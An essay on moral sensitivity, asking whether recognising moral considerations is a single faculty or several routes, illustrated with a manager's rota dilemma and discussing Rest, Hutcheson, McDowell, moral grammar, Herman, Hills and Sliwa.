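# Moral sensitivity: one faculty or several ways of recognising moral considerations

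## What moral sensitivity is

Moral sensitivity is the ability to recognise moral considerations across a range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. A nurse exercises this ability when she notices that a patient has agreed to an operation without understanding it. The term is used mainly in psychology and professional education, where researchers have studied moral sensitivity since the early 1980s as one part of moral behaviour. Philosophers have discussed much the same thing for far longer, under names such as discernment, attention and moral vision.

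An ordinary case helps to define the terms. Ruth manages a small team and is about to announce next month's work rota at a meeting. Sam, who is usually talkative, has gone quiet, which makes Ruth uneasy. In March Ruth promised Sam no weekend shifts, but the rota gives Sam two. The meeting invitation went to everyone on the team except the one colleague who would object.

### Features, considerations and competence

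A morally relevant feature is a fact about a situation that bears on what someone morally ought to do in it. The promise to Sam is such a fact, unlike the font of the rota. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of his student in occupied Paris, who had to choose between staying with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, and joining the Free French forces in England. The student gave weight to the claims of his mother and the Free French, but no comparable weight to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform, although his choice affected those things too. A person can pick out what matters in this way by noticing a plain descriptive fact that happens to matter morally, such as that someone has an infection, without perceiving any special moral property.

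A moral consideration is a morally relevant feature taken as counting for or against some action. The promise counts against announcing the rota as it stands and in favour of talking to Sam first. Recognising a consideration therefore requires seeing that a fact counts for or against an action, not just registering the fact. Ruth might remember the conversation in March without realising that the rota is now in question. This is why the usual definitions of moral sensitivity, including Graff's (2024), cover both which features matter and how they matter.

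A person can fall short in moral sensitivity by missing moral considerations or by seeing them where there are none. *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity* (Formosa, 2021) illustrates the second failure with Immanuel Kant's "fantastically virtuous" person, who treats nothing as morally indifferent and so finds a duty in every petty detail. If Ruth agonised over the moral meaning of the rota's font, she would be more easily stirred than other managers but no more sensitive in the sense meant here, because she would be getting the situation wrong.

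Moral competence is the wider ability to reach and act on sound moral decisions because of the considerations that support them, so doing the right thing by luck doesn't count. Suppose the scheduling software crashes and Ruth has to reissue last month's rota, which happens to keep Sam's weekends free. She has kept her promise, but this isn't evidence of competence, because she would have broken it if the software had worked. Graff makes the same point about AI systems, which may have behaved well so far only because their non-moral programming happened to match what morality required.

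### Rest's four-component model

Sensitivity is one part of competence, and the best-known account of the other parts is the four-component model, which the psychologist James Rest of the University of Minnesota set out in 1983. Rest came from the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, who mainly studied moral judgement, or how people reason about which action is right. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) kept much of Kohlberg's approach to judgement but treated judgement as only one of many constructs in the psychology of morality. A practical reason to look beyond judgement was that differences in it account for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in morally relevant behaviour, according to *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007).

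A co-worker of Rest's, Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, gives working definitions of the components:

- Sensitivity is the ability to interpret other people's reactions, to see which courses of action are open, and to work out how each would affect those concerned.
- Judgement is deciding which of these actions is the most justifiable.
- Motivation is the priority a person gives to moral values when they compete with others, such as income or the protection of an organisation.
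- Action, which Rest called moral character, takes persistence, courage and the practical skill to carry a decision through.

Ruth could manage any of these and fail at the next. She might recognise that the rota breaks her promise but reason badly, concluding that promises lapse once they become inconvenient. She might reason well, see that she ought to redo the rota, and still send it out because she wants it off her desk before her holiday. Or she might put Sam first, resolve to speak up, and lose her nerve when her manager joins the meeting. If she fails at sensitivity, she may never use her other abilities, however good they are, because she hasn't noticed anything that calls for them.

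Such gaps also turn up among professionals. Bebeau tested forty-one practitioners whom a licensing board had referred for ethics instruction, and thirty-eight of them showed a deficiency in at least one component. Eight were dentists disciplined for specialist treatment below a specialist's standard, and all eight had acceptable scores for sensitivity but low scores for judgement. In some cases of insurance fraud, the dentist had manipulated the system to get a patient needed care. This looked like greed but came from an unbounded sense of responsibility for patients, together with weak sensitivity or weak practical skill. Without a matching figure for dentists in good standing, the figure of thirty-eight is weak evidence of how far such deficiencies cause misconduct. The eight dentists are better evidence for the narrower point that a person can see what is at stake and still judge poorly.

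Correlations between tests of the four components also suggest that the components are separable, though less clearly. In a doctoral study that Bebeau cites, Di You compared the scores of sixty male and sixty female dental students on measures of all four, and found correlations between 0.004 and 0.26, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of this weakness must come from the tests, since imprecise measurement lowers correlations even between closely related abilities. But if each test had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for the imprecision would raise the highest correlation only to about 0.37. Earlier results that Jordan reviews are more mixed. Sensitivity and judgement correlated at 0.51 among first-year dental students, and at a statistically insignificant 0.24 among third-years, so the components may be more separable at some stages of training than at others.

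Sensitivity logically comes before judgement, since nobody can weigh a consideration that has not registered. But Bebeau stresses that the processes interact and that a person can start with any of them, so the model does not describe a fixed order in time. What someone cares about affects what they see. Aristotle's example was the coward, who overestimates dangers. Similarly, a manager who badly wants the rota finished may find it easy to read Sam's silence as agreement.

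Rest's notion of sensitivity is also broader than recognition alone. It includes thinking of possible responses and tracing their effects, and Rest held that no moral cognition is wholly free of feeling. Jordan finds that researchers use three definitions: recognition together with an emotional response, recognition alone, and recognition together with attaching importance to the issue. One reason to start from recognition alone is that requiring an emotional response makes feeling essential to sensitivity by definition, and whether it is essential is worth investigating.

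### Three routes in one case

The four-component model separates sensitivity from what a person does with it, but leaves open how a person notices a moral consideration. Formosa, following later work on the model, lists seven skills under sensitivity: reading and expressing emotion, taking others' perspectives, connecting to others, working with group differences, preventing bias, generating interpretations and options, and identifying consequences. These headings are useful for teaching, but several of the skills could rely on the same mental process, and any one skill could rely on several processes.

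Moral sensitivity can also be divided by route, meaning the way a moral consideration comes to register with someone. On the propositional route, a person applies a concept, a principle, an inference or someone's testimony to what they believe about the case. Ruth believes that she promised Sam free weekends and that the rota takes two away, so she applies the concept of a promise and concludes that she is about to break one. On the situational route, a person attends to the right elements of a situation and grasps how they fit together. Ruth may know who is coming to the meeting and who dislikes the new rota, but she has to connect the two facts to see that the meeting will produce agreement by leaving out the person who disagrees. On the affective route, the consideration registers through an emotion or other feeling about something in the situation. Ruth's unease at Sam's silence alerts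 her that something may be wrong before she has any idea what.

Each of these can work while the others fail. Suppose Ruth keeps careful records and checks every rota against a list of commitments. She finds the broken promise, but she is poor at reading faces, so she misses Sam's silence, and she sees the invitation as just a list of names. Now suppose instead that she notices the change in Sam at once, but has forgotten the promise and does not wonder who is missing from the invitation. Or suppose she understands meetings well and sees immediately what effect the objector's absence will have, but is untroubled by Sam's silence and unaware of the promise. These failures have different consequences because the considerations bear on different actions. The promise is a reason against the rota itself, Sam's silence is a reason to have a private word first, and the colleague's absence is a reason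 not to treat a quiet meeting as consent.

The pairing of facts with routes is only typical, since most considerations can be recognised by more than one route. A colleague could tell Ruth that Sam is upset, and she would learn by testimony what she might otherwise have felt. She could discover the missing invitation by applying a rule that everyone affected by a rota should have a say in it.

Jordan describes a case from the American car industry that shows something like a closed affective route. In the 1970s the Ford Pinto's petrol tank was liable to rupture when another vehicle hit the car from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. A recall coordinator at Ford reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote of a "muting of emotion" in the job, and said that a concern for human welfare that had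 once kept him awake at night had faded during his time there. He had the facts, but by his own account he had lost the feeling that would have made them strike him as reasons to act. This is one man's recollection and cannot rule out other explanations of his vote, but it describes a recognisable way of knowing a fact without registering it as a consideration.

### Revealing a consideration and making one

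The affective route is ambiguous in a way the other two are not. Calling a moral consideration "generated by affect" can mean that a feeling reveals a consideration that was already there. On this reading, Sam's distress already gave Ruth a reason to stop and ask, and her unease led her to recognise it. Sensitivity is then a matter of detection, and Ruth's feeling can be right or wrong about the consideration, which holds whether or not she feels anything. The phrase can also mean that the feeling helps to make the fact a consideration, so that Sam's silence has moral weight partly because Ruth responds to it with unease. In that case, there was no complete consideration for her to detect before she responded.

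The two are easy to confuse because feelings can also matter morally in a third, uncontroversial way. Sam's hurt is itself a morally relevant feature, and Ruth ought to take it into account as she would a broken arm. The disagreement, however, concerns the feelings of the person doing the recognising. If Ruth feels nothing, then on the revealing view she has missed something about Sam. On the simplest making view, something that would have counted had she felt uneasy does not yet fully count, so it is hard to say what she has missed. A more careful version ties moral weight to what people with suitable dispositions would feel, which allows the unfeeling Ruth to be at fault after all. Its defenders must then explain which dispositions are suitable without appealing to considerations that were already there.

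Formosa's Kantian account takes emotions to reveal moral considerations. It treats them, in the philosopher Nancy Sherman's phrase, as "modes of attention" that help people track what is morally salient. On this account, someone who has not cultivated sympathy may fail to see, when it matters, that another person is suffering, and overpowering anger can blind people to features of their situation. Both claims presuppose that there is something to see. This fits everyday talk of overreacting or being callous, though a defender of the careful making view can also explain that talk.

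### What remains open

Ruth's three possible lapses could all be failures of a single ability. A person can miss a faint star and a camouflaged moth for different reasons, though both are failures of sight. Moral sensitivity might likewise be a faculty, a single psychological system dedicated to one kind of task. The same system would then respond to promises, faces and seating plans. Or moral sensitivity might be several mechanisms that share only a purpose. Graff calls it "a capacity" but adds that a "cluster of capacities" may be more accurate.

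Another question is whether the ability must be conscious. Ruth might put off her announcement and talk to Sam without being able to say why. Rest and colleagues point to a large body of psychological research finding that people can report the products of their thinking but not the operations that led to them, so being unable to explain oneself is poor evidence that nothing registered. Some philosophers nonetheless hold that moral agency requires consciousness. In one version of this requirement described by Semler (2025), an agent must have "deliberative awareness" of its actions and conscious control over them. Whether recognising a moral consideration also requires this is a separate question.

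The answers affect how to assess and train moral sensitivity, in people or in AI systems. Educators already use tests built on Rest's model. If sensitivity is one ability, a fair sample of cases should be enough to rank people, and practice in remembering promises should also help Ruth notice who is missing from the room. If it is several abilities, two managers could get the same total score for different strengths, such as remembering commitments and reading faces, and a course that helped one manager might not help the other.

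## The case for a single moral faculty

Someone who calls moral sensitivity one faculty could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

### Four kinds of unity

One claim is that the faculty is innate, meaning that humans are born with a single system for recognising moral considerations, or with a plan for growing one, as they are with teeth. Experience could still fill in the details. The claim would be undermined if children turned out to build the whole ability from what they see and hear, as they learn table manners, without starting from anything specifically moral.

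A system can also be single in the sense that it does only moral work, which psychologists call being domain-specific. Ruth's alertness to Sam's silence is not domain-specific if she uses the same skill to tell when a customer is about to walk out. Whether a system is domain-specific is a separate question from whether it is innate. Nobody is born able to read, yet practised readers may develop a system that handles only print. Babies may be born with a tendency to feel distress when others do, and that tendency may later help them sell cars as well as comfort friends.

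Moral sensitivity might instead be a single faculty because people recognise every moral consideration by the same kind of process, whether that is something like perception, unconscious rules or feeling. It would count against this if a person recognised promises by one process and distress by another, and either process could fail while the other kept working.

Functional unity is a weaker claim. Several mechanisms are functionally unified when they serve one task and are judged by one standard of success. The immune system is one system in this sense, although skin, antibodies and white blood cells work in different ways. Finding that the mechanisms had no common task would count against functional unity, but finding more of them would not. If keeping track of promises and noticing distress were as unrelated as spelling and juggling, there would be no single standard for doing both well.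 Functional unity alone does not make moral sensitivity a faculty in the way that vision is one, because the mechanisms might be used mostly for other things.

### Hutcheson's moral sense

The Earl of Shaftesbury wrote of a "sense of right or wrong" around 1700, but Francis Hutcheson gave the first systematic argument for such a sense in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). He was arguing against philosophers who traced all moral approval to self-interest. If they were right, people would feel the same towards anything that benefited them equally, but people love a generous friend and not a fruitful field that is just as useful. They regard a man who helps them out of affection very differently from one who does the same service under compulsion. They feel indignation at a neighbour's blow but not at a falling beam that causes the same injury. They even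 admire kind acts in distant countries and past ages, from which they can gain nothing.

Approval must therefore have some source other than advantage. Hutcheson defined a sense as a tendency of the mind to receive ideas from objects, whatever the person wills. People don't choose to feel moral approval, so Hutcheson concluded that there is a moral sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), he thought this sense was innate, but not the ideas it produces, and cited the reactions of small children as evidence.

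Hutcheson's examples are good evidence against the self-interest theory. His argument for a special sense is weaker, because it works by elimination and so depends on his having considered every alternative. Adam Smith complained in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that Hutcheson, having excluded self-love and reason, did not consider that another known faculty might account for moral approval. Smith and David Hume both proposed sympathy, meaning sharing what another person feels. For Hume, someone who contemplates a generous character shares the pleasure it gives to others, and this pleasure leads to approval. Sympathy explains why people love a generous friend but not a fruitful field, without adding a new sense.

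Smith also argued that approval does not always feel the same. Anger is recognisably anger whether it is directed at a man, a woman or a child. But approving of a tender act softens a person, approving of a daring one elevates them, and Smith found no resemblance between the two feelings. This is evidence against approval being a single special emotion. It is weaker evidence against a single perceptual system, since seeing red and seeing movement don't feel alike either.

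In his best objection, Smith challenges defenders of a moral sense to find something for it to explain. He traces approval to four sources, which are sympathy with the agent's motives, sympathy with the gratitude of those who benefit, the observation that the conduct fits general rules, and a pleasure in useful arrangements like that taken in a well-made machine. Smith would credit the moral sense with any approval these sources left unexplained. He knew of no case in which the moral sense acted alone, although people often feel joy or fear unmixed with anything else. If Smith's list is right, it counts against both domain-specificity and a single kind of process, because at least some of the four sources also work outside morality and they differ from one another. It does not count against innateness, since a capacity for sympathy may be inborn.

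In *Making Sense of Moral Perception*, McGregor, a modern defender of Hutcheson, answers the common objection that a sense needs its own organ. Flavour may not have one, since the tongue detects the sweetness of a chocolate mint while the nose detects the chocolate. But the example helps Hutcheson less than it seems to, because flavour is one kind of experience that depends on two mechanisms. McGregor also takes the moral sense to be a faculty for judging benevolence in oneself and others, which is narrower than moral sensitivity. Ruth could judge her own and her colleagues' motives very well and still forget what she promised in March.

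### McDowell's single sensitivity

Another argument for unity concerns what it takes to have a virtue. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, and that nobody can fully have this sensitivity for kindness alone. He starts from the premise that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct. Kindness involves attending to other people's feelings, but indulging those feelings is sometimes wrong. Suppose Sam had no promise to rely on and begged Ruth for a free weekend, and the only person who could cover for him was a colleague whose turn it was to be off. The important fact would then be the colleague's right to the weekend, not Sam's disappointment. To be kind without acting wrongly, Ruth has to respond to rights as well as feelings, and know when to act on a right. Fairness consists in responding properly to rights,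 so full kindness requires fairness.

McDowell then generalises that any considerations can turn up together in one situation, so no one can fully possess any virtue without possessing them all. He concludes that the virtues are different manifestations of "a single complex sensitivity" rather than "a batch of independent sensitivities". He adds that no set of rules could capture what this sensitivity detects, and that the virtuous person does not weigh the competing reasons against each other. Once Ruth sees that the colleague's right settles the matter, Sam's disappointment is no longer a reason, in that situation, to give him the weekend.

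The opening premise is demanding, and someone who thinks that virtues only tend to produce right conduct can reject it. In ordinary speech, a person can be kind but rather unfair. McDowell would answer that the unfair person has a gentle disposition but not the virtue of kindness. His answer makes the conclusion depend partly on how we use the word "virtue". But whatever the word means, Ruth doesn't know how Sam's feelings matter unless she knows when something else should decide the case.

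This observation is evidence of coordination, which several mechanisms can achieve. A good doctor has to read scans and listen to patients, and has to know when a scan should override what a patient reports. She needs both abilities to diagnose reliably, but they are still different abilities, and she might lose the first through failing eyesight and keep the second. Similarly, Ruth might notice distress by feeling and rights by applying concepts, and still combine the two well.

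A defender of a single faculty could reply that something has to bring moral considerations together. Aristotle gave this role to practical wisdom, and *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* attributes to both Aristotle and McDowell's reading of him the view that practical wisdom unifies the virtues. But a person who can bring considerations together still needs some way of recognising them, and there could be several. McDowell explains virtuous action in two stages. A person's conception of how to live first interacts with their knowledge of all the facts that might engage a relevant concern, which makes one of the facts stand out. That fact then explains what the person does. This account doesn't require the person to have learnt all those facts in the same way. The ability to bring considerations together might not be specifically moral either, since people also have to see which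 fact matters most when they buy a house.

McDowell was not trying to discover a psychological mechanism, and he is suspicious of attempts to find one behind this kind of ability. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and explains that they are adding two each time. However long they continue correctly, what they have written does not rule out a later departure, such as writing 1004 and 1008 after 1000. The idea of a mental mechanism that guarantees the right continuation therefore goes beyond the evidence, and McDowell thinks it adds nothing to our confidence that the person will continue correctly. He allows that a hypothesis about someone's physiology could be good science, but treats that as a separate matter.

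Fridland (2017), in *Motor Skill and Moral Virtue*, thinks McDowell comes closest to a correct theory of virtue, but that his account still needs to specify which features people become sensitive to and how that sensitivity develops. Without those details, "a single complex sensitivity" describes what a virtuous person can do but leaves open how many mechanisms it takes. McDowell's argument fails to establish a single process, but it is a good argument for functional unity because it explains why a person cannot fully master one kind of consideration while ignoring the rest.

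### Universal moral grammar

The theory of universal moral grammar does propose a mechanism. It is modelled on the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is compatible with indefinitely many grammars, yet they settle on the right one, and he concluded that they have an innate system for acquiring language. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that moral knowledge might resemble knowledge of grammar, and *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy* lists Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail among those who have since defended the comparison. In a recent restatement, *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, Mahlmann (2023) looks for principles that generate moral judgements, are specific to moral cognition and are shared by all humans.

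Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, a doctoral thesis that answers its own title with "No", reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. People judge actions with the same outcome differently, depending on what the agent intended and what was only a side effect.
2. So they must represent actions in a complex and structured way.
3. Children do this well without explicit teaching.
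4. So some moral representations must be innate.
5. Moral judgements are fast, intuitive and reliable.
6. So the system behind them must operate, to some extent, separately from the rest of the mind.
7. So humans inherit a system specifically for morality.

Mikhail's evidence for the opening premise comes from variations on the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway train at the cost of one life. Participants thought it permissible to throw a switch that diverts the train onto a side track where it will kill one man, but impermissible to throw a man into its path. The psychologist Joshua Greene had explained this contrast by distinguishing personal harm, which provokes a quick intuitive reaction, from impersonal harm, which allows calm reasoning. Mikhail therefore added cases in which the agent only throws a switch. In one, the man on the side track is the obstacle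 that slows the train. In another, he stands in front of a heavy object that slows it, so his death contributes nothing to the rescue. Responses still varied between the switch cases, which Greene's distinction alone would not predict. People seem to track whether a death is a means to the rescue or a side effect of it.

Mikhail cites a 1980 study by Nelson as evidence of children's moral abilities. In the study, three-year-olds used motives and intentions to evaluate actions. Fu notes that Mikhail largely assumes moral judgements are fast and reliable, and offers little evidence for this.

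Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow. Telling a means from a side effect is part of understanding action in general. A child needs this ability to follow a story or to understand why her brother moved a chair. The trolley results could therefore show that moral judgement draws on a rich understanding of action, part of which may be innate, without showing that any part of the mind is used only for morality.

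### Fu's case for general learning

Fu argues that moral cognition comes from complex, flexible learning processes that also serve other psychological functions. Fu accepts Chomsky's account of language for the sake of argument, but argues that morality differs from language at all three of the levels the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying any information-processing system: what the system does and why, which representations and procedures it uses, and what physically carries them out.

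Fu compares the task of learning grammar with that of learning basic moral norms. Grammar is intricate, and children master its basics in about their first three years. Soon after that, native fluency becomes hard to reach. Basic moral norms, such as those about harm, fairness and loyalty, are simple enough for adults to teach directly, and people keep learning them throughout life.

Fu takes the point about simplicity partly from the philosopher Chandra Sripada. Mikhail had already replied in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* that Sripada mistakes what children learn. According to Mikhail, even young children's competence resembles a developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract, agency and tort (the law of compensation for wrongs). In his view, children would need no special equipment if they were learning only a list of commands such as "share your toys".

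This is a fair answer to the claim that moral knowledge is simple, but it doesn't show that children's evidence is too poor to teach them such a code. A child with a brother often hears remarks like "he didn't mean to", "she started it", "it was his turn" and "she promised". From these remarks, the child can learn to distinguish accidents from deliberate acts and can learn rules about turns and promises. The poverty argument needs an estimate of how much children could learn from such talk, and we can't get that estimate from the complexity of what they end up knowing.

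At the level of representation, Fu objects that if people share a moral grammar, everyone in a community should develop the same moral system from the cues they share. Yet members of a community disagree, sometimes to the point of civil war. People also revise their values when they move to another country, whereas learning a second language doesn't replace the grammar of the first. The point about disagreement is weaker, because children in one town don't all receive the same cues, and people who recognise the same considerations can still fight over facts, land or power. Nativists also distinguish competence (the underlying knowledge) from performance (its use on a particular occasion), so a bad judgement need not reflect a different grammar. It is harder for nativists to explain why people revise their values so easily, at least if they think the moral system is isolated from the rest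 of the mind.

At the physical level, Fu cites an experiment by Parkinson and collaborators (2011) that compared judgements about harmful, dishonest and disgusting acts. The judgements drew on distinct brain regions, which researchers associate with understanding actions, thinking about other minds and processing emotion. This counts against a single kind of process, and because these regions also have other functions, it counts against domain-specificity too. The evidence isn't decisive, because a moral faculty could be spread across the brain, and different subject matter could recruit extra regions on top of a common core, though nativists would then have to say what that core does.

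Defenders of a single moral faculty could also give up the comparison with language and keep the claim that the faculty is innate. Some evolutionary theorists do this, arguing that moral cognition evolved to help people choose and keep partners for cooperation, and that it is fundamentally a way of representing fairness. Fu objects that puritanical norms, such as those against drinking and dancing, seem to have little to do with fairness. The theorists reply that these norms let people display self-control, which marks them as trustworthy partners. Fu answers that people often practise self-denial where no partner can see it, and that drinking and dancing together can bring a group closer. If Fu is right, an evolved concern with cooperation may explain only some of the moral considerations that people recognise.

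Fu also argues from what language models can do, but the case against a dedicated faculty doesn't depend on that argument. The case also leaves more room for innateness than the blunt "No" suggests. Fu accepts that learning needs some inborn equipment, and nativists and their opponents disagree about how much there is and how specialised it is.

### Which claims survive

Domain-specificity is the least well supported part of the case for a single moral faculty. Sympathy, the understanding of action and the ability to learn rules all help people recognise moral considerations, but all have other uses. Nobody has yet met Smith's challenge by identifying a part of the process that is used only for morality.

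Humans probably inherit some of the abilities that moral sensitivity draws on, including a readiness to share other people's feelings and recognise their intentions, but the evidence doesn't show that they inherit a single system for morality.

The claim that there is one kind of process has little support. Hutcheson assumed it, McDowell's argument doesn't depend on it, and the brain imaging suggests otherwise. It could still be true if the propositional, situational and affective routes all rely on one hidden process. Testing that would require evidence about whether the routes can fail separately.

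Functional unity still holds, and McDowell gives the best reason to accept it. He allows that some situations offer no satisfactory way to act and that some questions about what to do have more than one right answer, so functional unity doesn't require a single right answer in every case. He holds only that a virtuous person should be able to recognise the right answer where one exists. By that standard, Ruth fails at the same task, seeing what she has reason to do about the rota, when she forgets her promise, doesn't notice Sam's silence and doesn't wonder who is missing from the invitation.

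## Recognising moral considerations through concepts and principles

Ruth finds the broken promise by the propositional route, applying concepts and principles to what she believes. This takes four steps:

1. She remembers telling Sam in March that he would have no weekend shifts.
2. She classes what she said as a promise, rather than a forecast or a hope.
3. She reads the rota, finds Sam down for two weekend shifts, and infers that going ahead would break the promise.
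4. She accepts that people have a reason to keep their promises, so she takes this fact to count against announcing the rota.

She recognises the consideration only at the fourth step, but she can go wrong at the earlier steps too. She may remember the conversation but think of it as small talk about how the spring was looking, or she may classify it correctly but never check the rota against it.

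Some concepts, such as callous, just and brave, describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call these concepts "thick". If Ruth classified leaving the objector off the invitation as underhand, she would already be counting it against the meeting.

Ruth's promise was about rotas and weekends, so the principle about promises covers them even though it doesn't mention either. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives the example of someone who promises his girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on their next date. The colour of his laces normally has no moral importance, but it matters now because of his promise. A short principle can therefore pick out an unlimited variety of features.

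### Rules of moral salience

To apply a principle to an action, a person first needs a description of the action. Elizabeth Anscombe made this an objection to Immanuel Kant, who wanted people to test the principle behind a proposed action by asking whether everyone could act on it. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, illustrates the objection with Anscombe's case of a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He can truthfully describe himself as moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants, and Kant's test gives different results for different descriptions. Ruth can likewise describe herself as publishing a rota, covering the weekends or breaking her word to Sam, and she will find nothing wrong if she tests only the first description.

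The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman answered in 1985 that people approach situations with "rules of moral salience", which they acquire through their upbringing. Each rule marks a kind of feature, such as lying, stealing or helping, as one that calls for moral thought. Herman holds that these are not moral rules, because people cannot tell from them what to do. A rule of salience about promises lets Ruth pick out "breaking my word to Sam" as a description she needs to test. She must judge separately whether a circumstance such as half the team having flu permits her to break her word.

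This division of labour lets the rules be crude. Tsu objects that the features they mark don't always matter, as with the pain of a blood test or a lie in a game of bluffing. Herman accepts that the rules leave out exceptions, because people couldn't use very complex rules as guides. Tsu thinks such rules would sometimes cause moral "hallucination", in which people see moral importance where there is none. But some false alarms are acceptable if a rule only prompts a closer look. For example, a nurse might pause over the pain of a needle for a second or two before recalling that the patient agreed to it.

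Missing a feature is usually more serious. Formosa, who offers his own Kantian scheme for training sensitivity, objects that Herman's rules make the scope of sensitivity too narrow and give too small a role to emotion and communication with others. Tsu makes a similar objection using the shoelaces, which no plausible list of rules would mention. Herman could reply that the rule about promises covers them, because anyone who takes promises seriously must attend to what they promised. Tsu answers that a person can take promises seriously and still overlook the laces after a long day at work. He is right that having the rule doesn't guarantee recognition. But a tired person can miss a consideration however they would normally recognise it, and the example doesn't show that someone who does notice the laces does so without the rule.

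Tsu also doubts that people apply rules when they notice what matters. When he promises to meet his wife for dinner, he sees keeping the promise as something to do, without checking whether anyone forced it out of him or whether keeping it would be immoral. He thinks unconscious checking is no more plausible, because there are too many possible exceptions for anyone to go through. This is a good objection to the view that people check every exception to a rule. It is a weaker objection to the view that they treat a promise as binding by default, unless something odd about the case makes them wonder, because we would expect Tsu's experience on that view too.

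In the later lectures *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares moral competence with reading. People learn to speak naturally through social life, but they have to be taught to read, and they learn in a particular language. Knowing facts is not enough for literacy. Someone who can date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi isn't musically literate. Moral literacy is similarly a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge.

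The comparison shows a weakness of learned rules. Herman stresses that some of the values people grow up with come from unjust or morally limited institutions. If Ruth had trained at a company where only written agreements counted, she might remember exactly what she told Sam yet never think of it as a promise.

### Testimony and understanding

Someone can have the right concept and still be bad at applying it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but not very good at identifying it. He can recognise flagrant cases, but when women he knows call certain men sexist, he often can't see why. Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

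Peter's difficulty fits an account of concepts that Tsu takes from the philosopher Paul Churchland. On this account, people classify new cases by their resemblance to a prototype, a cluster of features that typical examples share, rather than by a strict definition. Flagrant sexism is much closer to Peter's prototype than subtle sexism is. He can trust people who grasp the concept better, and so recognise considerations he would otherwise miss.

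How much a person learns from moral testimony depends on what the testimony includes. Hills calls a moral claim offered without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony". Suppose a friend tells Ruth only that it would be wrong to hold her meeting as planned. Ruth then knows that something counts decisively against holding it that way, but not what. If the friend adds that the one person likely to object has not been invited, Ruth learns what that consideration is.

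Hills argues that even then, Ruth may know that the meeting would be wrong, and have heard the reason, without understanding why. For Hills, understanding why is a set of six abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation, explain the matter in their own words, draw the moral conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They can also do the last two in similar but not identical cases.

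The abilities that extend to similar cases matter most for moral sensitivity, which has to work in unfamiliar situations. Suppose Ruth takes her friend's advice and invites everyone. The following month she invites the whole team again, but picks the one afternoon when the objector is always away. She has learnt a fact about one meeting without grasping what was wrong with it.

Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to swim, which people seldom learn just by hearing an explanation. She thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On her view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth. She still allows that relying on testimony is better for some people, including those like Peter who have good reason to distrust their own judgement.

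Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is nothing more than moral knowledge. Sliwa and Hills disagree about a case from Hills's earlier *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, but can't say what follows for fish or for animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Sliwa replies that Eleanor simply knows less than Mary. Eleanor may not know how farmers keep and slaughter animals, and so may not know what makes the practice cruel. On Sliwa's account, to understand why something is wrong is to know enough about why, and how much is enough depends on the context.

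It sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why she ought to give to charity but doesn't know why. This gives Sliwa's view some support, because it is evidence that understanding requires knowledge. But more knowledge might not be enough for understanding, since a person could learn many facts about farming and still be poor at applying them to fish.

Hills and Sliwa can both accept that Eleanor is badly prepared for the next case, but they differ over the remedy. Hills favours practice in moral reasoning, while Sliwa favours more knowledge, from any source. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* takes a position between them, arguing that testimony can provide understanding when it is cooperative rather than a matter of deference.

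Sliwa also objects that Hills's six abilities all involve giving explanations, following them or drawing conclusions, but people can learn from their own experience why sexual harassment is wrong and be unable to articulate what they have learnt. If Sliwa is right, some moral understanding doesn't depend on being able to state the relevant propositions.

### The uncodifiability argument

Uncodifiability is the thesis that no finite set of rules states every morally relevant feature and how it matters. The main argument for it combines ideas from Stuart Hampshire, Martha Nussbaum and John McDowell, and runs roughly as follows:

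1. A moral code has a finite number of rules, and each rule covers kinds of feature that could recur in other situations.
2. No description in general terms captures everything about a situation.
3. Some of what these descriptions leave out matters morally.
4. So for any code, there will be situations in which applying it mechanically gives the wrong answer.
5. People with good moral judgement can still recognise what matters in such situations, and in doing so they get something right rather than invent an answer.
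6. So what these people know is not a code.

The second premise comes from Hampshire, who called it the "inexhaustibility of description". It proves little by itself, because most of what a description leaves out is trivial. A description of Ruth's meeting, for example, might leave out the number of ceiling tiles in the room.

The argument's third premise comes from Nussbaum, who says that good friends respond partly to a shared history that could not be repeated even in principle, and that they treat each other as irreplaceable. Graff thinks this makes it plausible that no description of a moral situation is complete, but he does not commit himself to Hampshire's claim about experience in general.

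But a rule can direct someone to an unrepeatable fact without describing it. "Consider what you and your friend have been through together" is as general as "keep your promises", though each person who follows it will think of a different history. Nussbaum's example is more persuasive as a case where a rule doesn't show how such a history matters. If Ruth and Sam were old friends, the rule would lead Ruth to think about their past, but not to see whether that past made asking Sam for a favour more reasonable or more of an imposition.

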